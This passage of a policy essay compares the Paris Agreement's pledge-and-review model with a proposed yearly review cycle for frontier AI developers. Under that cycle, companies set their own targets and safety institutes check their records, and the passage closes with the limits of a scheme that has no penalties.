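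In other respects AI should be easier. The climate agreement has more than 190 parties, while perhaps a dozen or two companies build models near the frontier. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the temptation to free ride generally grows with the size of the group. Training the most capable models also takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Governments could ask chip suppliers and data center operators for records and check whether a company had left a large training run out of its inventory. This would work less well for smaller models and copies of open-weight models, which can run on much less hardware.

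### A minimal review cycle

An AI review cycle could start from the OECD's questionnaire and borrow the missing parts from the climate agreement.

| | Paris Agreement | Hiroshima framework | Minimal AI cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Countries | Organizations that volunteer | All developers of frontier models |
| Targets | Each country sets its own | None required | Each company sets its own, in a common format |
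| What outsiders can count | Tonnes of emissions | Nothing in common | Models, days of outside testing, hours taken to report an incident |
| Who checks | Expert reviewers and other governments | Nobody | Safety institutes, with access to company records |
| Timetable | New targets every five years | Yearly updates, if the organization wishes | New targets and a review every year |
| Penalty for missing a target | None | None | None |

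By the same date each year, every frontier developer would submit a list of its models, including internal ones, and a few targets for the next 12 months. Reviewers would compare the previous year's targets with the company's records. They could keep technical details confidential but would publish whether the company had met each target and whether its new targets were stronger or weaker. The company would then answer questions in public.

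None of this needs a treaty, but the safety institutes would need more staff, and companies would have to show outsiders records that they now share only by choice. A government could make the reporting compulsory at home and still let companies set their own targets, which is roughly the bargain in the Paris Agreement.

Suppose one company promises 14 days of outside testing for each new model and manages 10. Reviewers would report the shortfall, and judging by Tingley and Tomz's results, criticism has the most effect on partial failures like this. Suppose another company already tests for 10 days but promises only 5. It would get a perfect score. Printing the current figure next to the target would show that the company had promised less than it already does, but nothing in the pledge-and-review cycle could make it promise more.

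Skeptics could therefore still make their main objection, that companies will promise what suits them and that review without penalties cannot make them give up anything valuable. Reviewers also could not stop a company from leaving, as the United States left the Paris agreement. The American departure added an estimated 0.1°C to global warming, and other countries' emissions cuts still limit warming, but an AI company that left could be the one with the most dangerous model.
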